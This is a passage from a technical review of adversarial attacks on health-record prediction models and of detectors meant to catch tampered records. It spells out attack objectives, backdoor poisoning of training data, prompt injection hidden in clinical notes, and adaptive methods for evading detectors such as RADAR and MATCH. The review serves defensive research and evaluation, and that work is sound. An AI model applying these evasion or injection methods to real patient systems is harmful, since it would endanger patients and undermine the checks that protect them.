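It is not entirely clear what the experiment varied. The longer version describes 20 as the number of visits the attacker may alter, but the conference version (Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the maximum number of visits per patient in the test set. If the conference version is right, the model itself received shorter records, and the increase from 20 to 40 visits may reflect longer histories as well as wider access. The conference version does not include the access experiment or the two recommendations.

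The advice to restrict the "visibility" of records also goes beyond the experiment. Visibility determines who can read a visit, but the attack requires permission to change one. A clerk with read-only access to every record could plan an attack but not carry it out, while someone who enters codes can often do damage without seeing the older history. Chang and colleagues note that healthcare practitioners can normally query the model and control its input, which are the two abilities a black-box attacker needs. Limits on access can narrow what each practitioner can edit, but staff still have to write the current visit.

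Ye and colleagues do not report how the attack's success depended on which 20 visits were open to editing. Old visits are the easiest to lock, since few people have a reason to edit them, but locking them would help little if the model relies mainly on recent ones.

### Hiding the model

Access can also mean access to the model, which is how white-box and black-box attacks differ. LAVA, the white-box attack from *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, tries to make as few changes as possible and to make them hard to detect. It cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08.

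The area under the precision-recall curve, which is easily mistaken for accuracy, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging patients usually raises recall and lowers precision. A model that ranks patients at random scores about the same as the share of patients who have the outcome, so it scores about 0.10 if one patient in ten has it. A fall to 0.08 therefore means that the ranking had become nearly useless, or worse than random if more than 8% of patients had the outcome. It does not mean that the attack reversed 84% of predictions, and it is not directly comparable with MedAttacker's success rates.

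Ye and colleagues ran LAVA, which uses the model's parameters, on RETAIN with their own data, so its results can be compared with MedAttacker's. LAVA succeeded on 12.34% of heart-failure records, 10.85% of kidney-disease records and 11.39% of dementia records. MedAttacker, which works without the parameters, succeeded on 8.98%, 8.84% and 14.68%. Hiding the parameters therefore lowered the success rate by two or three percentage points for heart failure and kidney disease, but not for dementia. Ye and colleagues suggest that the dementia dataset was too small to train a model with reliable gradients. LAVA was not the strongest possible attack on the dementia records, so its results are not an upper limit on what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

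Hiding the numerical score might help more. When Ye and colleagues removed parts of MedAttacker one at a time, still against HiTANet on heart failure, success fell most, from 23.05% to 18.02%, when the attack no longer chose substitutes by their effect on the score. It fell to 20.83% without the step of choosing a visit before a code, and to 22.19% without the initial measurements, in which the attacker deletes codes one by one. Blocking only those measurements would therefore lower the success rate by less than one percentage point. Limiting the total number of queries could do more, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many MedAttacker makes. Probing 20 visits with about four codes each takes roughly a hundred queries, and each attempt at five swaps takes up to 50 more.

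An attacker may not need the model's scores. The decision-based attack in *Boundary on the Table* uses only the model's final decision, and its success rates on credit-card applications were above 95%. Many features in such data can change gradually, unlike medical codes, so the result may not carry over to health records. It does show that returning yes or no instead of scores is not enough to stop attacks in every field.

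An attacker can also get around the restrictions by training a stand-in model on similar data and finding changes that fool it, since these may also fool the target. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) found that, on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, word swaps made for one model also moderately lowered the accuracy of others. Health insurers and large hospitals have plenty of similar data for training a stand-in.

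Attackers who poison the data may not need access to the model. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) tested this on models that predict mortality, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. By tampering with less than 5% of the data, the researchers reached an average attack success rate of 97%. The same poisoned data worked on logistic regression, a simple neural network and a recurrent network. The attack required no knowledge of any of these models, so keeping the model secret or switching among the three did not prevent it.

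### Which measurements and hours are most sensitive

If a few entries decide the prediction, a hospital might be able to find and guard them before an attacker does. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) tried to locate such entries in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They used vital signs and laboratory values from MIMIC-III, not medical codes, so an attacker could change each value by small amounts. Each record had 19 measurements over 48 hours, and a recurrent network predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.91.

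For a record X, the method searches for an altered record X̃ that minimises

max{logit_y(X̃) − logit_ỹ(X̃), −κ} + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁.

A logit is the network's raw score for an answer, y is its original answer and ỹ is the wrong one. The first term falls as the wrong answer's logit overtakes the original answer's, and κ, usually zero, sets how large a lead it needs. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of change. This kind of penalty pushes most changes to exactly zero, so the attack concentrates on a few entries, and a higher λ gives fewer but larger changes.

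Sun and colleagues attacked only the records of patients whom the model had classified correctly. Changing about 27 of a record's 912 values (3%), each by no more than 15% of its range, made the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had predicted would survive. It was harder to change a prediction from death to survival.

They then scored each measurement at each hour by multiplying the share of patients in whom the attack changed it by the largest change it made in any patient. Sodium (0.64) and carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) had the highest total scores over the 48 hours for false predictions of death. For false predictions of survival, the highest were creatinine (1.95), a marker of kidney function, and sodium (1.48). Body temperature was near the bottom for both types of error. Measurements were generally more sensitive in recent hours than in earlier ones,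 but breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were more sensitive earlier. The pattern was similar across five divisions of the data.

The score is higher for a measurement that needs a large change to fool the model than for one that needs a small change, if the attack alters both equally often. For example, if an attack alters two measurements in 10% of patients, one by at most 0.5 of its range and the other by at most 0.1, the first scores 0.05 and the second 0.01. Yet the second is easier to forge unnoticed. Sun and colleagues also filled missing values with each patient's average, and laboratories do not test blood every hour, so some of the "sensitive" entries were probably never measured.

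Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, also worked with MIMIC-III. Their method, TSAttack, uses the time structure of a record to build the attack and then looks for sensitive patterns over time. They suggest using these patterns to support dynamic monitoring, which means deciding what to watch as a patient's condition develops. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest using their scores to decide how often to repeat expensive blood tests. They did not test whether patients would do better or whether the hospital would catch more errors. Sensitivity is also a property of the trained network, so it would be risky to drop a test because it barely affects the network's output, as the test may still be vital to the patient.

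The idea is more promising as a guide for checking records. For coded records, a hospital could remove each code in turn, measure how far the score moves, and ask a second person to confirm the few codes that move it most. An average record would need about 164 extra predictions, which take little computation. But the check would happen after any tampering, so a diagnosis that an attacker had deleted would not be there to confirm. An attacker who knew the rule could also spread the effect over several less important codes. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested whether such checks lower the attacks' success rate.

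### Newer models

MedAttacker's three targets predate the large EHR foundation models, and evaluations of the newer models mostly measure something other than robustness to attack. *FoMoH* (2025) includes an overview of existing foundation models for structured records and how their developers evaluated them. The overview has columns for how well a model separates patients with and without an outcome, how well its probabilities match reality, and how fair it is, but none for robustness. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) likewise compares how well language models and CLMBR-T-Base, a foundation model built for coded records, predict outcomes such as death or pneumonia from genuine coded histories.

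Privacy researchers have attacked the newer models, but with a different aim. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether someone can work out that a particular patient was in the training data. Many such attacks need only the model's numerical output, which is another reason to release as little of that output as possible.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject. It tests language models that query MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The researchers altered questions by changing one condition so that the database no longer supported any answer. One question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium went above a certain level. The patient received no insulin after the high potassium result at 10:00, but a model reported the dose given at 09:00. Average success for the larger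 models fell from 62.2% on the original questions to 37.9% on the altered ones.

This experiment altered the questions and left the records unchanged, so it did not test an attack on medical codes, but its results are still useful for choosing a model. Kimi-K2.5 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the original questions (82.4% against 74.6%) but much less reliable on the altered ones, where the evidence was missing (37.1% against 53.5%). Instructions to check the evidence changed success on the altered questions by between −2.2 and +6.1 points, depending on the model. Further training helped far more, raising a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6%. Recognizing missing evidence would not expose a deleted diagnosis, because a model that correctly reports finding no diagnosis gives the answer the forger wants.

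Language models also bring a risk that RETAIN and SAnD do not have. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a patient's record to steer the system towards a decision the attacker wants. An attacker can put such an instruction in a clinical note but not in a medical code, which comes from a fixed dictionary. A hospital that replaces a code-only model with one that also reads notes therefore gives attackers another way to attack it, even if the new model is better at resisting changed codes.

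## Experiments with detectors of manipulated records

The models in the attack experiments ran without any protection. A detector is a separate test that checks a model's input and flags records that look manipulated, so that someone can review them before acting on the prediction. A hospital can add one without retraining the model, which helps if the model comes from a vendor. Researchers have built several detectors for patient data, mostly for vital signs and laboratory values, and one caught more than 90% of the attacks in its tests. However, few of the attacks were designed to evade the detector.

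### How RADAR rebuilds a record

In *RADAR* (2020), Wang, Tang and colleagues built a detector for intensive-care records. They used data that Sun and colleagues had prepared from MIMIC-III, in which each record holds 48 hours of 19 vital signs and laboratory values, not medical codes. The detector is meant to protect a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital. The network's accuracy of 89.4% is slightly below the 90.5% that would result from predicting survival for all 33,521 patients, but its AUC of 0.81 means that it ranks patients by risk far better than chance.

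RADAR's main part is an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses the input into a short summary and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. The encoder processes the 48 hours in both directions and condenses them into two lists of 16 and 32 numbers. Such a short summary would lose much of the information about a long hospital stay, so an attention step gives the decoder weighted access to the encoder's output for each hour.

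Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on unaltered records. Training minimises

L(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + L_reg(θ),

where x is the record, x′ is the rebuilt version, and L_reg is a penalty that keeps the parameters θ small. The autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding ordinary records. Given an altered record, it should return something closer to the ordinary pattern, and the gap between the two versions then gives the manipulation away.

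The idea comes from Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017), a detector for images. Wang and colleagues chose it because it needs no examples of attacks, works with any existing model and does not rely on anything specific to images.

### Three tests on the rebuilt record

RADAR's reconstruction test measures the distance ‖x − x′‖ between a record x and its reconstruction x′, either as the sum of the absolute differences or as the largest absolute difference.

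The divergence test runs the prediction model on both versions. Let p be the model's probabilities of death and survival for the original input, p′ its probabilities for the rebuilt version, and m the average of the two. The test calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, p′) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ p′ᵢ log(p′ᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the predictions agree and at most log 2, about 0.69. For example, the heart-failure patient's score fell from 0.70 to 0.33 after three swaps. If an autoencoder undid all three, the predictions would be 0.33 for the altered record and 0.70 for the reconstructed one, and the divergence would be 0.07.

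The entropy test, which MagNet lacks, uses only the prediction for the rebuilt version:

H(p′) = −Σ p′ᵢ log p′ᵢ

With two possible outcomes, entropy depends only on how close the prediction is to 50%. It is 0.69 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attack pushes a record across the model's decision boundary, so the prediction for the rebuilt version should be uncertain. But many genuine patients have an intermediate risk. The heart-failure patient's score was 0.70 before the attack, with an entropy of 0.61, and 0.33 afterwards, with an entropy of 0.63. If the rebuilt versions kept those scores, only a threshold between 0.61 and 0.63 would separate them.

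RADAR flags a record if any of the three measures exceeds its threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest setting each threshold so that, for example, 95% of unaltered records pass. If each measure wrongly flags 5% of them, the three together flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how often they flag the same records. Wang and colleagues give a single pass rate of 95% for their experiments and do not specify whether it applies to each measure or to all three together.

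### RADAR's results

RADAR caught more than 90% of the altered records when the changes were large. The entropy test contributed by far the most, and RADAR clearly outperformed a version with only MagNet's two tests.

Detection was weaker for smaller changes. In these experiments, the attack kept altering a record until the total change passed a limit between 0.5 and 1.5, on measurements scaled to run from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, the attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed, and the version that made the smallest changes needed a total change of 0.52 on average. If both experiments measured change in the same way, which is not certain, the best detection rates come from attacks that changed records two or three times as much as a careful attacker would need to.

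It is also unclear whether the method would work on medical codes. In Ye and colleagues' heart-failure data, a typical visit is a list of 8,692 values, of which four are ones and the rest are zeros. An autoencoder that always returned zeros would have a reconstruction error of only 4, and the error would still be 4 after an attacker swapped one code for another. A better autoencoder would learn which codes tend to occur together and flag a code that doesn't fit, but the swap of 496 for 491.8 would probably still go undetected.

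### Flipping the prediction of a flagged record

In the experiments, RADAR reverses the model's prediction for a flagged record rather than sending the record to a person. If the model predicted that a flagged patient would die, RADAR changes the prediction to survival. Wang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that there are only two possible predictions.

This rule makes the results look better than they would be in use. Suppose that a share s of the attacks fooled the model, that the detector catches a share d of all altered records, and that it catches successful and failed attacks equally often. Reversing the flagged predictions then gives an accuracy on altered records of

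s·d + (1 − s)(1 − d).

When a detector catches 90% of manipulated records and reverses the model's prediction on each one, its effect on accuracy depends on how many attacks succeeded. If every attack succeeded, the detector raises accuracy on the manipulated records from 0% to 90%. If only a quarter succeeded, it lowers accuracy from 75% to 30%, because it also reverses nine tenths of the correct predictions. MedAttacker came close to the second case, fooling HiTANet on 23% of heart-failure records.

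The paper's figures for the gain vary. The abstract reports an improvement in accuracy of more than 90%. The results section reports a gain of more than 10% from feeding the rebuilt record to the model and a further gain of more than 60% from the detector.

On unaltered records, accuracy with RADAR was the same or slightly higher. This is surprising, because reversing a random 5% of the model's predictions would lower its accuracy from 89.4% to about 85.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that most of the wrongly flagged records were ones the model had already misclassified. This is plausible because the entropy test picks out uncertain predictions. However, accuracy can only rise if the model was wrong on more than half of the flagged records, which is not guaranteed at a hospital with different patients.

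An attacker could also exploit RADAR's rule. Instead of finding changes that fool the predictor, the attacker only has to make a record look strange, for example by entering bizarre values for a measurement that the predictor barely uses. The predictor still gives the right answer, but the reconstruction test flags the record and RADAR reverses the answer. This attack needs no knowledge of the predictor's parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

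*ReLATE+* (2025), a defence for time series in general, responds to an alarm by identifying the type of attack and then selecting a model that resists it. With health records, the simplest response is to withhold the prediction and ask someone to check the data, which works only if alarms are rare.

### Detecting attacks from explanations

Another approach looks at how the model arrived at its prediction. SHAP values divide a prediction among the entries of a record. For entry i out of M, the SHAP value is

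φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of other entries, and f(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the entries in S. The formula averages what entry i adds over every order in which the entries could arrive.

In a record with two codes, A and B, the expected risk might be 0.10 with neither code known, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.50 with both. A adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. B's is 0.15. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.40. Real records have far too many combinations to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

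Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a neural network to recognise altered images from SHAP values computed inside an image classifier. Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, applied SHAP values to health records, reasoning that even a small change to a record may greatly alter which entries the model relies on.

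Watson and Al Moubayed trained RETAIN on two datasets. On MIMIC-III it predicted death with an accuracy of 81%. On Henan-Renmin, which holds 62 examination and test results for each of 110,300 patients, it predicted high blood pressure with an accuracy of 73%. The white-box attack LAVA reduced these accuracies to 43% and 44%. They do not specify which MIMIC-III entries they used, but these may well have been codes, since LAVA works on discrete entries. If so, this experiment is the closest of the detector studies to the problem of altered codes.

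Watson and Al Moubayed's supervised detector, SHAP-MLP, is a small neural network trained on the SHAP values of both genuine and altered records. Two others, SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE, are meant to detect previously unseen attacks. Each is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the SHAP values of genuine records only, and a simple classifier then classifies each record by its reconstruction error. They compared these detectors with an older method, kernel density, which checks whether the model's internal representation of a record lies close to those of genuine records.

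The table gives the share of records that each detector correctly classified as genuine or altered. It also includes results for chest X-rays, which were attacked with PGD and C&W, two standard methods for images.

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, same attack as in training | X-rays, other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-MLP | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| SHAP-AE | 65% | 53% | 79% | 77–79% |
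| SHAP-VAE | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83–84% | 66–72% |

SHAP-MLP did best on both sets of health records, but on X-rays it did little better than chance, or worse, once the attack changed. The detectors designed for unseen attacks still did well on X-rays, but on health records they did worse than the older density method. On Henan-Renmin they were close to chance, if the test had about as many altered records as genuine ones.

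Watson and Al Moubayed tested transfer between attacks only on X-rays. There is no evidence that any of these detectors would work against a second kind of attack on health records, and SHAP-MLP's X-ray results suggest that its scores of 77% and 81% might drop against one. Even SHAP-AE and SHAP-VAE depend partly on known attacks, because the classifier that judges the reconstruction error is trained on both altered and genuine examples.

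The results are also hard to translate into practice because accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure. A detector with 77% accuracy might miss many attacks but raise few false alarms, or the reverse.

### Attacks on the explanation itself

A detector of this kind relies on explanations being hard for an attacker to control. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) tested that assumption on images. Its ADV² attacks cause a classifier to make a wrong prediction and its explanation method to produce an explanation the attacker has chosen. Watson and Al Moubayed leave to future work an attack designed to disturb SHAP values as little as possible.

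In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (2023), Razmi, Lou and colleagues developed an attack that changes the explanation for a prediction but not the prediction itself. A doctor might then see the correct risk of death with the wrong reasons for it and treat the wrong problem. They attacked RETAIN, a model that calculates each entry's contribution as part of its prediction, and again used the 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory values from MIMIC-III.

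The attack looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

α‖Φ(X̃) − ω†‖ + γ‖X̃ − X‖₁ + β·max(0, z_other − z_orig).

Φ(X̃) is the explanation of the altered record, and ω† is the explanation the attacker wants, such as another patient's explanation. The second term limits the changes to the original record X. In the last term, z_orig is the model's raw score for its original answer, and z_other is its raw score for the other answer. This term is therefore zero as long as the prediction stays the same.

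In RETAIN, the explanation and the prediction come from the same weights, so changing one easily changes the other. If the prediction flips, the attack halves α and doubles β until the original prediction returns, then takes a few extra steps away from the decision boundary. These corrections tend to leave records close to the boundary, where a detector like RADAR might detect them. Razmi and colleagues therefore added a "confident" version, which requires the original prediction to score higher than the other by a margin.

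RADAR, the one existing detector tested, caught 100% of ordinary attacks on RETAIN but a much smaller share of the attacks on explanations. This is understandable, since two of its three tests check for anomalies in the prediction, which attacks on explanations leave unchanged. The third, a reconstruction test, has little to detect because the attack changes only a few values, mostly in the last hours.

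Their defence uses an autoencoder with the same design as RADAR's to rebuild the record, and the doctor sees the explanation for the rebuilt version. Rebuilding smooths out sudden isolated changes, and neighbouring hours supply enough information to recover something like the original explanation.

Razmi and colleagues compared denoising with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the record many times and averages the resulting explanations. They used 100 records and three measures: how many of the most important entries matched the attacker's target, the same comparison hour by hour, and a distance that accounts for how each measurement's importance changes over time. Denoising did better on all three.

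The attack was not designed to get past the autoencoder, so it is unclear how well denoising would work against an attacker who expected it. The study also does not report how much denoising changes the explanations of unaltered records. A sudden, isolated change in a record can reflect a real emergency, and smoothing it away could hide the entry a doctor most needs to see.

### How adaptive attacks broke image detectors

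An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker may not know that a detector exists, may know its type but not its parameters, or may know everything about it.

Researchers defeated all ten detectors of manipulated images that they examined. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of images altered by a simple attack. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

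Carlini and Wagner got past a detector they knew by adding it to the attack's objective, so that the search looked for an image that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The kernel density method, which Watson and Al Moubayed later used as their comparison, failed on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals. The method worked at first on handwritten digits, but adaptive attacks beat it with larger changes, some of which people could begin to notice.

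In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, the defense on which RADAR is based. They assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet's autoencoders, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for altered images that passed all of them. These images also passed the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The changes were 40% to 50% larger than without MagNet, but still small.

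Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that an attacker could get past MagNet, a defense that uses autoencoders, without knowing about it. Their attack concentrates its changes on the most important pixels and leaves the others untouched. About 90% of the altered digits and 80% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures got through, compared with 10% and 52% for an attack that spreads its changes more evenly. Altered health records resemble the concentrated kind, since an attacker changes a few codes and leaves the rest alone. Autoencoder detectors may therefore also do poorly on coded data, although Lu and colleagues tested only images.

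Researchers have since made adaptive attacks a standard part of testing, but these attacks are often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. Many designers had reused an attack written for an earlier defence. One technique that worked well against detectors was to choose a genuine input from another class and alter the target input until the network's internal representations of the two matched. With health records, the attacker would alter a high-risk patient's record until its representation matched that of a real low-risk patient's record.

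### The adaptive tests that are missing

Wang and colleagues did strengthen the attack that they used against RADAR. The basic version resembles Sun and colleagues' attack and minimises L_y + αL_x, where L_y falls as the wrong answer overtakes the right one, and L_x is the size of the change. The stronger version minimises

L_y + αL_x − βN(x | x̃, I).

N is the density, at the original record x, of a normal distribution centred on the altered record x̃. Wang and colleagues intended this term to make altered records follow the same distribution as genuine ones. But its covariance is the identity matrix I, so the density is a constant times exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/2) and depends only on the distance between the two records. The term is in effect another penalty on large changes and contains no information about other patients.

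The results fit this reading. In the version that penalises the total change, the new term reduced the average total change from 0.82 to 0.52, but the divergence between the distributions of altered and genuine records rose from 0.74 to 0.81, meaning that they became less alike. In the version that penalises the largest single change, the divergence fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The strengthened attacks were useful for evaluating RADAR because they succeeded more often than the basic ones and triggered it less often, but their objective did not include any of RADAR's three tests.

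A fully adaptive attack would minimise something like

L_y + αL_x + Σ cₖ max(0, Mₖ(x̃) − δₖ),

where Mₖ stands for RADAR's three measures, δₖ for their thresholds and cₖ for the weight of each. The added terms are zero once a record passes all three tests. The attacker can calculate gradients through both the autoencoder and the predictor, so this is the same kind of search that defeated MagNet. An attacker without access to RADAR could train autoencoders on similar records, and researchers can obtain MIMIC-III itself.

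Another missing test concerns the safety margin, the lead for the wrong answer at which L_y stops falling. Wang and colleagues note that this margin is commonly zero. Widening the lead then doesn't reduce L_y any further, so the attack may leave the prediction near 50%. If the prediction for the rebuilt record is also near 50%, the entropy test is likely to flag it. An attacker could require a clear lead for the wrong answer, but this would take slightly larger changes. Razmi and colleagues found that such a margin helped their attack on explanations avoid detection, but nobody has shown how much it would help an attack that reverses predictions.

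*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of patient data, also explicitly assumes that the attacker does not know about the detector or try to avoid it. The researchers improved several detectors of altered glucose readings, vital signs and other measurements. They simulated attacks on each patient, identified the patients whose predictions shifted least, and trained the detectors on those patients' data, including some altered examples. This raised the share of attacks caught by 16.2% on average when the attacker lacked access to the prediction model and by 3.93% when the attacker had it.

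### Is detection easier than correct classification?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging a manipulated record is almost as hard as predicting correctly despite the changes, if computing time does not matter. The proof works for any distance metric, including the number of changed codes.

Suppose a detector withstands four changed codes for a certain patient. This means that the system predicts correctly on the true record and that, for every version with up to four changes, it either predicts correctly or raises an alarm. It is then possible to build a classifier that withstands two changes and never raises an alarm:

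1. Run the detector on the record. If there is no alarm, use the prediction.
2. If there is an alarm, search all versions within two changes of this record for one that causes no alarm, and use the prediction for that version.

The search always finds a record that causes no alarm, because the true record is at most two changes away and causes none. Any record it finds is at most four changes from the true record, and within that distance every prediction without an alarm is correct.

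Anyone who claims to have built a strong detector is therefore also claiming to have built a strong classifier. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of their designers had claimed to have built one.

The search in step 2 takes far too long for images but might be feasible for coded records. A record with 164 codes and ten substitutes for each has about 1.3 million versions within two changes, which would take 22 minutes to search at a thousand predictions per second. Someone who claims that a detector withstands four swapped codes could therefore be asked to demonstrate a classifier that withstands two.

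### False alarms when tampering is rare

A detector can be useless if tampering is rare, even when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose 100 records in a million are altered, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 would be genuine. At five minutes each, checking every alarm would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

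In general, if a share π of all records is altered, the detector catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance that a flagged record really is altered is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

When the share of manipulated records (π) is very small, the false alarm rate (f) matters far more than the detection rate (d). In this example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds ten true alarms, while lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% removes about 40,000 false ones.

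| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Nobody knows how common tampering is, but a larger share of alarms would be true if it were more common. If one record in a hundred were altered, 15% of the alarms would be true even with a false alarm rate of 5%.

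Laboratory tests don't show how common attacks are in practice, because researchers decide how many to include. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on the signals of medical monitors, acknowledges that its share of attacks was a design choice. Its procedure is still a good model for tests on health records. It sets each detector's threshold on normal data to reach a chosen false alarm rate, applies the threshold unchanged to new data, and reports the resulting false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, which is stricter than RADAR's 5%. If SHAP-MLP's errors on MIMIC-III were evenly divided between false alarms and missed attacks, it would flag 23% of genuine records.

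The false alarms would affect some patients more than others. Among the X-rays that Watson and Al Moubayed's detectors for unseen attacks misjudged, 40% showed an enlarged heart, compared with 29% of all the X-rays. Elnawawy and colleagues found that statistical outliers in genuine MIMIC records made up 6% of the average patient's values but 23% of values for the most unusual patients. People with severe or rare illnesses are likely to trigger more alarms, so they would face more delays if alarms hold back predictions.

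The burden of an alarm also depends on how easily someone can check it. In the glucose-monitoring system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the sensor can repeat a suspicious reading. A reviewer who doubts a diagnosis from three years ago can't repeat it and has to look for other evidence in the record. Wang's second detector, MATCH, does this automatically by comparing notes with measurements.

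## Checking codes against notes, test results and coding rules

An illness usually appears in several parts of a health record. A patient with kidney failure should have a diagnosis code, high creatinine results, notes that mention the kidneys, and perhaps a record of dialysis. If a forger changes only the code, it no longer matches the other entries. Detectors that use one type of data, such as RADAR, miss these mismatches. A hospital can look for them by comparing codes with notes and test results, or by applying rules about which codes can go together.

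### How MATCH compares notes with measurements

*Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2020) presents MATCH, a defense for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model uses the discharge summary, a written account of the hospital stay. Wang and colleagues consider these summaries vulnerable to tampering because outside dictation companies often produce them. MATCH compares each summary with 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the last 120 hours of the stay, on the assumption that the attacker cannot alter those measurements. All the data come from MIMIC-III.

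They built the detector in three steps:

1. They trained two models to predict readmission from unaltered data. One was Clinical BERT, a language model for medical text, which used the notes. The other was a recurrent and convolutional network, which used the measurements.
2. They took the list of numbers that each model computes just before its final scores. The two lists are not directly comparable, so they trained two small networks, p₁ and p₂, to project them into a common space where the lists for the same patient lie close together.
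3. They set a threshold δ, chosen by the share of genuine records that should pass. MATCH raises an alarm if

‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖₂ > δ,

where m₁ is the note, m₂ the measurements, and F₁ and F₂ the trained models without their final layers.

Training in the second step minimises only the distance between the two projections. Both networks could reduce that distance to zero by outputting zeros for every patient, which would make the detector useless. The published objective has no term to prevent this. The networks evidently did not collapse completely to the same output for every patient, since the detector caught some attacks, but a partial collapse would have weakened it.

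### MATCH's results

Wang and colleagues attacked the notes with Text-FGM, which uses the gradient to replace important words with other real words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. With 16% of the words changed, MATCH detected more than 60% of each type of attack, but it wrongly flagged 20% of genuine records in the Text-FGM test and 30% in the DeepWordBug test. It did worse when the attacker changed fewer words. Adding a spelling check brought detection of DeepWordBug close to 100% with almost no false alarms, but this check would not help detect forged medical codes because they contain no spelling mistakes.

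These false alarm rates are far too high for routine use. If 100 records in a million were altered, only about one alarm in 3,300 would be genuine, even at the lower rate of 20%.

Like RADAR, MATCH reversed the model's prediction for every flagged record. The model's predictions were correct for 67.2% of unaltered notes and 40.7% of notes with 16% of the words changed. MATCH raised accuracy on the altered notes to 52.5%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

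The model that uses the trusted measurements also predicts readmission poorly, with an AUC of 0.65 against 0.768 for the model that uses the notes. Wang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because MATCH uses the model only to extract features, but they did not test the detector with a better or worse model. Both models learn features that help to predict readmission, so if the measurements contain little information about it, the two projections will often be far apart for unaltered records too, and only a loose threshold will let those records pass. This may explain many of the false alarms.

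Neither attack tried to evade MATCH. An adaptive attacker would look for words that reverse the prediction while keeping the distance below δ. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) describes a similar attack on images and sound, which aligns inputs of different types to mislead a model. An attacker who can edit both the notes and the measurements could make them agree. Wang considers it unrealistic for an attacker to alter every type of data, but hospital staff may be able to edit several.

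### If the attacker changes codes

A developer could adapt MATCH to protect codes by replacing Clinical BERT with a clinical sequence model and comparing its features with those from measurements or notes. Nobody has reported how well this version works, and there are reasons to expect worse results than from the original.

The changes to codes would probably be smaller than the changes to words that Wang and colleagues tested. Five codes are 3% of an average heart-failure record of 164 codes, while the smallest budget in their tests was 4% of the words. Words and codes are not equivalent units, but detection was already weaker at low budgets.

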